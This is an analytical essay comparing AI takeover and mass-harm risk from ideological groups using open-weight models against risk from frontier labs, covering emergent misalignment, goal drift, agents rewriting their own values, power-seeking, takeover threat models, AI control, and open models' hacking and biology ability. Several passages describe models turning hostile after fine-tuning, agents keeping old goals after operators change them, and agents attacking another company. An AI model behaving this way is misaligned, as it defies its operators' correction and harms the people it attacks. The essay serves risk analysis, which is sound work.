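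The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear link to size. This conflicts less than it seems to with Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that insecure code had consistent effects only in models with more than 200 billion weights. None of the eight models here has more than 70 billion, and insecure code was also among the weaker datasets for Domingues and colleagues. Ministral lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so part of its apparent malice may be incompetence. Qwen3.8-27B may have scored so low because the fine-tuning method had little effect on its unusual design.

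Researchers still dispute why a model's character spreads like this. One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a villainous persona the model learned in pretraining. Another is that the model learns the intent implied by its new training data. Other explanations focus on the training process itself. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect varies a lot between questions, and that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning can partly predict which answers will turn out badly. This fits the idea that fine-tuning brings out some hostility already in the model.

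The controls are fairly reassuring for the gentle sect. Domingues and colleagues found almost no misalignment in models they trained on harmless answers, and peaceful sermons are presumably closer to those answers than to insecure code. But Domingues and colleagues also list experiments in which other researchers produced emergent misalignment from innocuous-looking material, including facts that hint at a particular persona and even aesthetic preferences. If a sect venerates a founder with a violent past, a model trained on its texts might pick up the founder's violence too.

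Careful developers can often prevent the problem by stopping training early. Schreiber and Goldstein could have avoided broad misalignment this way in five of the seven runs where insecure code caused it, while keeping at least 90% of the intended skill. Somebody has to test the model during training to know when to stop, which a lab is more likely to do than a small group of enthusiasts, and the murderous sect would have no reason to stop early.

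That sect wouldn't get a disciplined follower either, because emergent misalignment produces a model that gives vicious answers to some questions and ordinary answers to others. The advice about electrocution went to the user, so the sect's own members could get similar advice. In the study by Domingues and colleagues, a larger share of the models' answers were also muddled or meaningless after fine-tuning. These experiments measured what models write in reply to a prompt, and a model that calls for the eradication of humanity in one reply may do nothing about it in the next.

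Open models start from a slightly worse position. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) compares how 24 models behave under pressure, and closed models averaged 4.05 on its five-point scale while open ones averaged 3.41. The nine lowest-scoring models were all open, but OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b came seventh overall, so the gap probably has more to do with how much effort developers put into alignment than with publishing the weights. A model can also behave badly under pressure without holding an ideology.

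### Sticking to it

An agent with a cause has to keep pursuing it. If an agent had a 1% chance each day of permanently losing sight of its goal (an invented figure), the chance that it was still pursuing it after a hundred days would be about 37%. Researchers call this "goal drift", and *Technical Report* (2025), an early study of it by Arike and colleagues, found it in every agent tested. The study followed agents through more than 100,000 tokens (pieces of text, mostly words or parts of words). Drift was worse when the task was long and required the agent to adapt, and when something in the agent's surroundings pushed it towards a different goal. Agents seemed to drift partly because they increasingly copied patterns from earlier in the record instead of following their instructions.

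Newer models are much better at keeping to an assigned goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) put agents in charge of a simulated hedge fund with instructions to maximise profit, then sent them news and messages urging them to invest in companies with low emissions. The older GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, while the newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and the open Qwen3-235B, kept to it for all 30 steps with only minor fluctuations.

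This steadiness was easy to break. When the newer models took over a portfolio from GPT-4o-mini after it had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction, including Qwen3-235B. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across versions of the experiment. In another test, Menon and colleagues replaced the goal with its opposite after 15 steps, and Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old one. Both results suggest that earlier actions can influence an agent more than its operator's current instructions. An ideological agent might therefore lose its doctrine by working from a less committed agent's notes. Worse, it might keep the doctrine after its operator has changed their mind.

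A model can also fail to adopt a doctrine at all. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) tests agents that play people with an assigned set of values, such as traditional or secular ones. It looks at each agent's first two conversations, before the agent has built up enough memory for others to have influenced it much. Some of what looks like drift in such agents may be a failure to adopt the values from the start. GPT-4o seemed to give its assigned values less weight than Google's models did.

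*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) provides the best evidence that a standing doctrine can shape an AI's work over a long task. In the study, Claude Opus 5 agents improved a program over 15 rounds of up to half an hour each, and every round began by reloading a file with a short statement of values. Some agents' statements favoured bold change, and others favoured caution. On one programming-contest problem, every agent with the bold values switched to a new kind of search, while every agent with the cautious values kept the old kind. Across the six tasks, programs written under different values started out similar and grew further apart over the rounds, because each round built on the code from the one before.

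Liang and colleagues then let the agents edit their own values while working on the same contest problem. The performance differences between the groups shrank to about a third of their earlier size. The value statements grew to several times their original length and mostly turned into advice about the task. A creed about boldness is mild, and nobody would expect an agent to defend it strongly. Still, the values seem to have stayed constant earlier mainly because the software kept restoring the file.

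A sect could easily write software that does the same. As long as the software is running, a lapse in one round need not carry over into the next, and the model doesn't have to believe anything in a deep sense. However, the sect would need to keep records of past failures from leading the agent astray. It would also need to protect the file from the agent, because an agent that can rewrite its own instructions may well end up with different ones, and a fully autonomous agent would need roughly that ability.

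None of these experiments involved a murderous doctrine, and the longest runs lasted hours. Newer models hold their goals better than older ones did, so the weakness may not last. If agents today were half as likely to pursue the doctrine as in the worked example, the total risk from the twenty independent groups would fall from 1.6% to about 0.8%, almost exactly the labs' total.

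## How much the developer's values matter

Some people think the main danger is the ideology built into an AI, whoever builds it. Elon Musk, the most prominent of them, is worried about his commercial rivals rather than a sect using an open-source model.

### Misgendering and nuclear war

On 31 October 2023 Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan that creating a digital superintelligence "seems like it could be dangerous". According to the Chinook Observer's *Elon Musk reveals his greatest fear about artificial intelligence*, he thinks a disaster like the one in the *Terminator* films will happen only if somebody programs an AI with the "woke mind virus". This is his name for a kind of identity politics that he considers divisive and hostile to merit.

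A few months later, a user of X asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether it would misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a prominent transgender woman, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Gemini answered no. On 25 February 2024 Musk called this "extremely alarming", since Gemini would be at the heart of every Google product, as Daily Dot (2024) reported. In another conversation with Rogan, which Sportskeeda quotes, he imagined an all-powerful "woke nanny AI" and said: "It just executes you if you misgender someone." (He put the chance of a good outcome from AI at 80%.)

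*Musk issues woke AI warning*, a report by the radio station AM 920 The Answer, gives the fullest version of the argument. Musk says that other companies' chatbots have rated misgendering as worse than global thermonuclear war, and that a very powerful AI with those priorities could decide that killing all humans is the only certain way to prevent misgendering. According to SPORTbible, he told Rogan in a 2025 conversation that the remedy is an AI that seeks the truth.

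Musk describes an AI that kills everyone to prevent misgendering. Presumably nobody at Google wants that, so the disaster would be a failure of alignment, in which an AI takes one value to an extreme that its developer never intended. This could happen with almost any value. For example, an AI that cared about truth above everything could decide to kill everyone because dead people can't lie.

Musk's own chatbot, Grok, also gave the answer he had condemned. When the fact-checker Robert Graham asked it the question about Jenner, it replied that it is "never acceptable to intentionally misgender someone". The Daily Dot found that other users got more nuanced replies that still opposed misgendering, and that ChatGPT had given a similar answer about racial slurs the year before. A chatbot's reply to an absurd hypothetical is poor evidence of what a powerful agent would do. It is better evidence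 that developers don't get the values they want, because Musk had promoted Grok as an alternative to this sort of answer. Musk's explanation is that the internet contains so much "woke" text that the attitude is hard to remove. That is plausible, but if it is right, the developer's politics matter less.

### Developers who would welcome a successor

Some people in AI hold views that seem dangerous. The computer scientist Richard Sutton thinks AI will inevitably replace humanity and that people should plan for the succession instead of trying to prevent it. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On the Gladstone Report* (2024), the consultancy Gladstone AI mentioned Sutton and others who agree with him in a 2024 report for the US State Department.

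In its executive summary, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) blames competition between the labs, not the developers' values. Mowshowitz complains that its account of how humans could lose control leaves out people who might free an AI deliberately because they think it worthier than us.

It is hard to tell how many developers would welcome being replaced by AI. Mowshowitz mentions that, by some accounts, 10% of people in the field would, but he gives no source. Fortune (2025) reported that Peter Thiel struggled to answer when asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel is an investor rather than a developer, and hesitating over a question is very different from building something to kill people. Still, if someone with Sutton's views had the final say over a lab's most capable model, people could no longer assume that the lab's intentions were safer than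 a sect's.

### When nobody can choose the values

The usual reply is that nobody can yet reliably give an AI any values, good or bad. *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that, since nobody knows how to align AI, the big companies don't have a safe situation that hobbyists with open models could ruin. The developer's intended values are then secondary. This reply depends on two premises.

One premise is that goals and intelligence can vary independently, which Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis. A system could be brilliant at planning and still have no goal except calculating more digits of pi. If so, a developer who failed to give an AI decent values couldn't count on it to acquire them as it became more intelligent. The thesis is only about which goals are possible, not which ones training is likely to produce.

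The other premise, known as instrumental convergence, is that power is useful for most goals. More computers, more money and not being switched off would help an AI whose goal was to calculate digits of pi, and they would also help one whose goal was to convert everybody to a religion. So an AI that accidentally picked up a more or less arbitrary goal would often have a reason to take control from humans.

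Harris and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Alexander Turner and others, which proves that, in certain simplified environments, most goals make it optimal to keep more options open. The proof concerns perfectly optimal agents, which real models are not. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that even an AI with a use for power would, if rational, try to take over only if it saw at least a realistic chance of success.

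If both premises hold and alignment fails, a sect's agent and a lab's agent could end up equally dangerous, regardless of the sect's scriptures or the lab's published principles. TIME quotes the Gladstone report's warning that advanced systems "may be uncontrollable if they are developed using current techniques". On this argument, how much the developer's values matter depends on the chance that alignment works.

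### A formula for the developer's values

Consider a system that is already capable of taking over. The chance that it causes an existential catastrophe is

H = a × v + (1 − a) × m

Here a is the chance that alignment works, meaning that the system pursues the values its developer intended. The chance of catastrophe is v if alignment works and m if it fails. The formula averages v and m, weighted by the likelihood of each case.

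Suppose v is 0.02 for a commercial developer and 0.6 for an ideological one, and m is 0.5 for both, because coming from a lab doesn't make an accidental goal safer. As before, these numbers are invented.

| Chance that alignment works (a) | H, commercial | H, ideological | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.452 | 0.510 | 0.058 |
| 0.5 | 0.260 | 0.550 | 0.290 |
| 0.9 | 0.068 | 0.590 | 0.522 |

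The two systems are almost equally dangerous when alignment rarely works, but the ideological one is almost nine times as dangerous when alignment nearly always works. The difference in risk is a × (0.6 − 0.02), because m is the same for both developers and cancels out. Better alignment therefore makes the developer's values matter more. People who dismiss Musk's worry because alignment is unsolved should take it more seriously as alignment improves.

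Better alignment also makes the ideological system slightly more dangerous in absolute terms, because its intended goal is riskier than an accidental one (0.6 versus 0.5). Alignment research would help a murderous sect much as it would help a lab, but a gentle sect with the same v as the lab would become safer, as the lab would.

H applies only to systems that are already capable of taking over. In the earlier worked example, each of the three lab systems had a 10% chance of being that capable, and each of the twenty ideological systems had a 0.1% chance. If we multiply those chances by H and treat all the systems as independent, the total risk is 13% from the labs and 1.0% from the ideological groups when a is 0.1, and 2.0% and 1.2% when a is 0.9. (The labs' totals are higher than before mainly because an m of 0.5 is pessimistic.) The labs are the larger risk in both cases, but by a factor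 of about thirteen when alignment is hard and less than two when it is easy. The claim that ideological AI is the greater danger is therefore strongest if alignment has mostly succeeded, though most people who make the claim probably don't have that case in mind.

In the formula, alignment either works or fails, but a real model might take on only some of what its developer wanted. A lab that tries to make a model kind and only half succeeds could still get a model that is reluctant to kill people. If this lowers the commercial m to 0.4 and a is 0.1, the difference between the developers rises from 0.058 to 0.148. Narrow fine-tuning sometimes makes models hostile, which could raise the ideologue's m and widen the difference further. So the developer's intentions can matter even when alignment usually fails, though much less than they do when it works.

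### Care, haste and profit

A developer's values also affect how hard it tries to get alignment right. If a commercial lab cuts its testing to beat a rival to market, and this lowers a from 0.5 to 0.2, its H rises from 0.26 to about 0.40. A more careful lab that kept a at 0.5 would be as dangerous only if its values were bad enough to raise v from 0.02 to about 0.31.

Carelessness has the same effect on the gentle sect, which starts with the same good intentions. For the murderous sect, the same fall in *a* lowers *H* slightly, from 0.55 to 0.52, because an agent that ignores its instructions may do something less deadly than the sect wanted. Members of that sect have a selfish reason to be careful about alignment, but no reason to protect anyone else.

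A fair comparison has to count profit and winning the race as values too. Harris and colleagues, who drew on conversations with more than two hundred people in governments, companies and AI safety organisations, conclude that competition pushes the labs to put investment in capabilities ahead of safety and security. The full report includes an account of a major lab testing autonomous agents whose abilities it didn't understand well, with no monitoring or controls. Mowshowitz thinks the worries are real but the evidence is thin. He points out that the report quotes three worried insiders, who could easily be the three most worried of the two hundred. He also thinks competition could lead people to build power-seeking AI on purpose, without malice or any failure of alignment, because such systems get more done.

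Profit can also shape the model's own values. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, expects a growing share of training to consist of automated exercises in tasks like programming and AI research, scored for success but not for decency. This could produce a model that cares about making progress every minute and avoids anything the task doesn't strictly require. A model for counselling or teaching would probably get more training in kindness than one for logistics. Davidson suggests training a programming model in a simulated company with colleagues and customers, and sometimes judging how it treats them.

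Commercial motives can also push labs towards safety. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* compares AI developers to restaurant chains, which often have better customer service than individually owned restaurants because they have more reputation to lose. Similarly, a nasty remark by one copy of a commercial model embarrasses the company that runs millions of copies. This is a good reason to expect labs to prevent public rudeness and visible crimes, but a weaker reason to expect them to prevent dangers customers can't see, especially if a competitor is about to release something better.

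A developer's values also determine what it releases. According to Mowshowitz, Meta said in 2024 that it intended to build human-level AI and then make it open source. A company might do this for commercial reasons or because it believes in openness, but a sect could get the weights just as easily either way.

v may also be higher than 0.02 for a company whose model does exactly what the company wants. If such a model could take over the world, whoever controlled the company could use it to do so. The blog post *The Oligarch Control Problem* (dw2, 2025) argues that the few people who will control the most advanced AI deserve as much attention as misaligned AI. In the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*, the researcher David Duvenaud describes a slower route, in which the pursuit of growth leaves people with less and less economic and political leverage,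 even if nobody holds an extreme belief. Open models have an advantage here, because people can own them outright instead of using AI on a company's terms.

### Fanatics and conquerors

Researchers who study ideological fanaticism as a long-term risk think a fanatical mindset may matter more in the long run than any political system, because fanatics can create and change political systems. They define fanaticism by three features that reinforce each other. Fanatics are completely certain of their doctrine, divide the world into good and evil people, and will use any amount of violence to win. By this definition, someone with radical opinions who listens to evidence and rejects violence isn't a fanatic.

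Their evidence is mostly historical. They looked at 116 episodes of deliberate mass killing since 1800 that each caused more than 100,000 deaths. The ten worst account for 68% of the deaths, and the researchers consider fanaticism a major cause of eight of those ten. They attribute 69% of all deaths from mass violence in the period to fanatical actors. Until now a small group could rarely kill on this scale without controlling a state, but the researchers think a group with a sufficiently powerful AI might manage it. They also point out that an AI that faithfully obeys a fanatic is no protection against the fanatic, which matches the formula's result when a is high.

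The researchers admit that motive is hard to classify, and critics think they overstate the role of ideology. The Mongols conquered much of Asia with little need for a doctrine, and European colonisers had a huge advantage in weapons whatever they believed. In this view, extreme inequality of power causes atrocities, and ideology is mostly incidental. The researchers answer that the United States was overwhelmingly dominant from about 1990 to 2015, a period with relatively few great atrocities, so it matters a great deal who holds the power. The critics reply that the values of whoever holds it can change. If they are right, keeping the most capable AI in a few well-meaning companies is dangerous in itself, and spreading it through open models might even help.

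Another dispute concerns violence by people who thought of themselves as reasonable. In Indonesia in 1965–66, anti-communists killed between 500,000 and a million people, with encouragement from Western governments that claimed to stand for freedom. The researchers count this anti-communism as fanatical and say that it betrayed liberal principles. Critics object that communists excuse their own side's crimes in the same way. They have a point, because if a creed counts as fanatical whenever its followers commit a massacre, the claim that fanatics commit most massacres is circular.

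The pursuit of profit has also led to mass deaths. The researchers blame eight of the ten worst cases mainly on fanaticism. The other two are the First World War and King Leopold's Congo, where the main motive was greed. People also ran the Atlantic slave trade for profit, but the researchers left it out because most of its deaths came before 1800.

A bigger problem for this comparison is that almost none of these fanatics wanted everyone dead. A fanatic who divides the world into the saved and the damned normally wants the saved to survive. One estimate is that 500 million to a billion people could count as ideological fanatics, but it is based largely on surveys of support for religious or political violence, and expressing support for violence is much easier than killing someone. The number who want human extinction must be far smaller. The historical evidence therefore supports a fear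 of mass murder and tyranny much better than a fear of extinction. Tyranny would be existential only if it were permanent, though people who are certain they are right have a motive to make it permanent.

### Would a human tyrant be worse than a misaligned AI?

The examples so far have assumed that an AI with accidental goals is much more dangerous than one that a commercial developer has aligned. That may be wrong if a person uses the aligned AI to take over the world. Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, but he isn't confident in this and calls his paper a rough research note.

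He compares how people and models acquire their values. Evolution favored selfishness and cruelty in humans when these helped them survive and reproduce. Developers reward models for being helpful, harmless and honest, and can watch them much more closely than anyone watches a child. He thinks present models are kinder and more patient than most people, so an average model might make a better ruler than an average human.

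But a person who seizes the world is more likely than most people to be narcissistic, ruthless or sadistic. If an AI seizes it, its training has gone badly wrong. Davidson thinks this is stronger evidence about the AI's willingness to accept human control than about its other values. Its developers might have made it care about human happiness but failed to make it obey them. A human tyrant might also want revenge, which Davidson considers less likely in an AI. However, a tyrant with absolute power and unlimited wealth would have fewer practical reasons to mistreat people.

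Much of the disagreement in the LessWrong discussion is about how hard alignment is. One commenter accepts Davidson's conclusion if alignment is easy but rejects it if alignment is hard, because a takeover would then be more likely and the AI that carried it out would probably have worse values. Another points out that models trained by trial and error often learn goals quite different from the ones their trainers wanted, and sees no reason to expect those goals to be recognisably human. Davidson thinks people and models divide the world into similar concepts, so he expects an AI's goals to be understandable and broadly good.

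The strongest reply to Davidson is that almost no competent human wants human extinction, whereas an AI could cause it while pursuing any number of unrelated goals. Even a cruel tyrant usually wants subjects. Another commenter answers that past tyrants needed other people to run their armies and economies, and that Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced everybody on Earth with machines he preferred. The commenter who raised extinction still thinks this would be very different from killing everyone, because the survivors and their descendants might one day recover.

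In terms of the formula, Davidson suggests that v could exceed m when the developer, or whoever controls the developer, wants to rule the world. Better alignment would then make their AI more dangerous, as it did for the murderous sect. This could happen even at a company with no ideology. But the argument offers little support for thinking that an extinctionist sect is safer than a lab, because the sect has deliberately chosen the outcome that Davidson's critics fear an AI would cause by accident.

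## How far open models trail, and what the gap protects against

In the worked example, each lab system had a one-in-ten chance of being able to overcome the people and machines defending against it, while the ideologues' model had a one-in-a-thousand chance. Those numbers were invented, but open models do trail the best closed ones, by four to seven months in most measurements from 2026. The safety this provides depends on which abilities lag and how people use the time.

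### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between January 2023 and October 2025, the best open model trailed the best closed one by three months on average, or about 7 points. From January to May 2026, the average gap was four months and 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

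Epoch calculated the four-month lag by taking the highest-scoring open model on each day of the period and finding the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. To account for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results, and it counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of these recalculations. This method favors open models, and the lag grows to six months if they must have the higher score outright. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro was already five months old and had scored 153.5, but the margins of error are wide enough that Kimi might count as having caught up with it.

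The gap in points also suggests a longer lag. The highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so at that rate the 8-point gap is about seven months of progress.

Britain's AI Security Institute separately measures how far open models trail in hacking ability. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short exercises in skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The easiest suit someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, and the hardest usually require more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February.

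The seven-month figure comes from simulated computer networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan, both of which an autonomous agent would need. The networks had no active defenders, so the results are better evidence of how the models compare than of how they would perform against a well-guarded company.

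*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also finds the model level with Opus 4.6 at hacking. But it places the model's overall ability closer to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released six months before GLM-5.2.

Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, in August. It was so good at exploiting security flaws that the company decided to hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By October, GLM-5.3 had the highest hacking score of any open model on Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models*. Closed models had reached that score six to seven months earlier. Open models also trailed by about seven months on a test that asks about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. These figures don't show that the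 gap has widened since July, because Epoch and AISI use different tests.

### What the months leave out

A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability if the leading models have just improved sharply. ExploitBench, one of CAISI's tests, measures how well a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2, which was four months behind by the usual measure, scored 21%. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which AISI had tested two months before GLM-5.2 came out, scored 57%. Moonshot's later Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, The Decoder reports.

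The same thing happens on a general index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that GLM-5.2, with a score of 51, matched GPT-5.4 after only 3.4 months. By then, Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

The benchmarks may also overstate open models' abilities. Epoch notes that these models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. CAISI found some support for this in a private test of translating code between programming languages. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 19 percentage points on that test and by 12 on a well-known public programming test, although the margins of error are large. Labs also don't always release their best models, so outside comparisons may leave them out. This matters here because a dangerous lab system might well be one the lab has not released.

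A lab can also run enormous numbers of copies of a model at once, whereas anyone using an open model has to find the computers. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one long attempt at its simulated attack costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro. A small sect could raise the roughly $46,000 needed for a thousand attempts with GLM-5.2, but large numbers of agents working for months would be much harder to pay for. Somebody who only wants instructions for a weapon and help with laboratory mistakes needs very little computing power, so the labs' advantage in computers offers little protection against that kind of misuse.

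The real gap is smaller than the measured one. AISI thinks it slightly underestimates open models, because it didn't make the special effort that a determined user would to get the best out of them.

A model's refusals matter too. In August 2026 the safety non-profit SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests, but none of the ten tasks that involved building an attack without stating a malicious purpose. CAISI tested the model as released, before anyone had stripped out its refusals.

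For the murderous sect, the relevant comparison is with the best closed model that would help it. That model may be much weaker than the labs' best, and could even be weaker than GLM-5.2. Closed models' safeguards do fail, and The Next Web mentions hundreds of general-purpose jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though a lab can fix those. Refusals don't offer the same protection against a misaligned system inside a lab, which could act without being asked.

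### Training an open model for harm

A developer can test how dangerous an open model could become by training it for harm before releasing it. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss-120b. Its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks, then compared it with o3, one of OpenAI's leading closed models, and with other companies' open models. This is a better guide to what an ideologue could do with the model than testing a version trained to refuse harmful requests.

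Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3 on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI's researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss-120b could add some new biological capability, and the company released it in August 2025.

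The result was mildly reassuring about gpt-oss-120b, because similar open models already existed and o3 remained slightly ahead. But a year after o3's release, Kimi K2.6 scored about four points above it on Epoch's general index, so "no better than o3" no longer describes the best open models. Making a pathogen also takes more than answering laboratory questions well, so the study is stronger evidence that open and closed models had similar abilities in biology than that either could cause a pandemic.

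### From months to danger

The length of task that AI models can complete has recently doubled roughly every four months. At that pace, a closed model with a lead of *L* months can handle tasks 2^(L/4) times as long as the best open model can. That is twice as long for a four-month lead and about 3.4 times as long for a seven-month lead. If the best closed model could complete tasks that take an expert 40 hours, the best open model could complete 20-hour tasks if it were four months behind and 12-hour tasks if it were seven months behind.

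This is much less than the hundredfold difference in *c* in the worked example. The example could still be right, because *c*, the chance of overcoming the defenders, might be close to zero until a model can sustain a long enough attack. But such a threshold would protect people only until open models crossed it. If nobody improved the defences, open models would reach the labs' present *c* of 0.10 in about seven months.

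The labs would have more capable systems by then, but perhaps not capable enough to keep the ranking the same. With *c* at 0.10, the twenty groups sharing one model would have a total risk of about 10%. The three lab systems would reach only 7.3% even if they were certain to overcome the defenders, because in the example they are unlikely to have a catastrophic goal and somebody might stop them. So the time lag can't keep the ideologues' risk low by itself. The world also has to become much harder to attack by the time an open model matches what the labs have today.

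### How the lead might protect people

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks the gap could protect against dangerous open models. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* he puts the closed models' lead at about six months and expects it to last. If closed AI is aligned and open AI is dangerous, the closed systems will have those six months to warn people, prepare and work out a strategy. He thinks the balance between attack and defence will favour defenders even after that. AISI similarly treats open models' lag in hacking ability as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models before anyone can download equally capable ones.

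Dickson's *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* quotes an exchange in which Daniel Kokotajlo describes a more direct form of protection, an army of superintelligent systems. He imagines a minor lab publishing a model in 2028 that is as capable as a closed one from February 2027. If the army failed to detect a terrorist group using the published model to make mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of normal biological molecules, which immune systems might not recognise), he says it would still have a way to stop the mirror life or at least keep people safe. He adds that he is not confident about any of this.

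The control researcher Buck Shlegeris makes the more modest argument that aligned or controlled models could defend against misaligned ones. His argument doesn't require a perfect defence. He adds that the safer models could compete with the misaligned ones for resources and do safety research in the meantime.

All three arguments depend on the size of the lead, but a lead gives both time and superior strength, and one can grow without the other. If AI progress sped up until the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every month, models with a six-month lead could complete tasks 64 times as long. That would make Kokotajlo's army more plausible, but hospitals, software companies and governments would still have only six months to prepare.

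### Is the lead long enough?

Dickson argues that Kokotajlo's defence would need global surveillance, with the United States monitoring most users of open models worldwide and intervening by force within about two years. No country could do this alone, however good its AI, and he sees little sign that the United States and China are close to doing it together. Kokotajlo's scenario *AI 2027* mentions no such system. Dickson adds that AI models already give some help with biological weapons, while the army of superintelligences that is supposed to provide protection does not exist, so the danger may arrive well before the protection.

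This is a strong objection to relying on AI to find every dangerous group, particularly if an agent could copy itself to new machines. It is a weaker objection to defences that don't involve watching anyone. A company can use a closed model to find and repair flaws in its own software, and a government can prepare its hospitals for an outbreak, without knowing who has downloaded an open model. It is unclear whether people can put these defences in place within half a year.

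In software, even a fix can help attackers. Epoch reported in October 2026 that its researchers had given GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to the browser's users. GLM-5.3 worked out how to exploit the flaws in six releases, at about $1,000 each, and a victim would only have to click once. Users were exposed even though the defenders had found these flaws first. Firefox's developers could deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, but many organisations install updates slowly. Zhang mentions early polling in which experts increasingly thought that AI may favour attackers in cybersecurity, at least for now.

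Biology is worse for the defenders. A better AI might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but people would still have to test, manufacture and deliver it while the disease spread. Alexander is fairly relaxed about this because most bioterrorists are incompetent. Among the attacks by non-state groups that Wikipedia lists, the median death toll is zero. He also expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so that a small attack would push governments to act. He says the best counterargument is that attempts are so rare and AI progress is so fast that nobody may attempt an attack between those two stages. He replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, which is possible but is a guess about a handful of very unusual people.

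The argument that the gap protects people is stronger for extinction than for mass death. An engineered disease could kill millions before anyone had a treatment. To kill everyone, it would also have to overcome months of quarantine, improvised protection and medical research. If more capable AI systems helped the survivors with this work, a six-month lead over open models could matter a great deal even after the first attack had succeeded.

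### Weights that improve with age

The measurements describe what an open model can do when it is tested. Later training methods can make the same model more capable, so one that was safe to publish in June may not be safe by the following spring, and nobody can withdraw it then.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only two months after releasing GLM-5.2. The company built both on the same base model and attributes every gain to post-training, the training that follows pretraining (announcement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). If that account is right, more post-training could have given GLM-5.2 much of GLM-5.3's hacking ability. Tests of GLM-5.2 could measure only the abilities that Z.ai had drawn out by then. OpenAI's worst-case study had the same limitation, since its researchers could use only the training methods they had in 2025.

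Alexander takes some comfort from the idea that people with open weights, unlike a frontier lab, can use a model but not improve it. Z.ai's improvement doesn't quite refute this, because Z.ai is a large AI company with staff, data and computing power that a sect would lack. But the sect could use other people's work if a university group or a rival company published a better way to train an existing model, or the retrained weights themselves. An open model's lag behind the labs on its release day is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it will eventually become. Defences also improve over that time, though, so a model that gains ability slowly may still fall further behind them.

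### If the stronger systems are not aligned

Alexander's argument depends most on closed AI being aligned, and he doesn't claim that it is. If the labs' systems are misaligned, their lead provides no protection from open models and makes the labs' systems more dangerous.

People who think the danger lies mainly in the labs therefore have a reasonably consistent position. The labs' systems are the more capable threat if alignment fails, and they can help contain the open ones if it succeeds. The earlier calculations about developers' values left out this help. With alignment working 90% of the time, they gave a total risk of 2.0% from the labs and 1.2% from the ideological groups. If aligned lab systems cut the ideologues' *c* to a fifth of its value, the ideologues' total would fall to about 0.24%, and the labs would again be much the larger risk. Nobody has measured the size of this effect,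 and whether a fivefold cut is realistic depends on the objections about time, surveillance and biology.

Shlegeris's version requires less, because a developer might get useful defensive work from a misaligned model if the model is kept under control. That seems feasible for checking software, where people can inspect a proposed repair before installing it. A system that hunted hostile agents across the internet at high speed would be much harder to supervise, and it would need the kind of access that a misaligned AI would try to get.

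Attacks can also come from the labs' own models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

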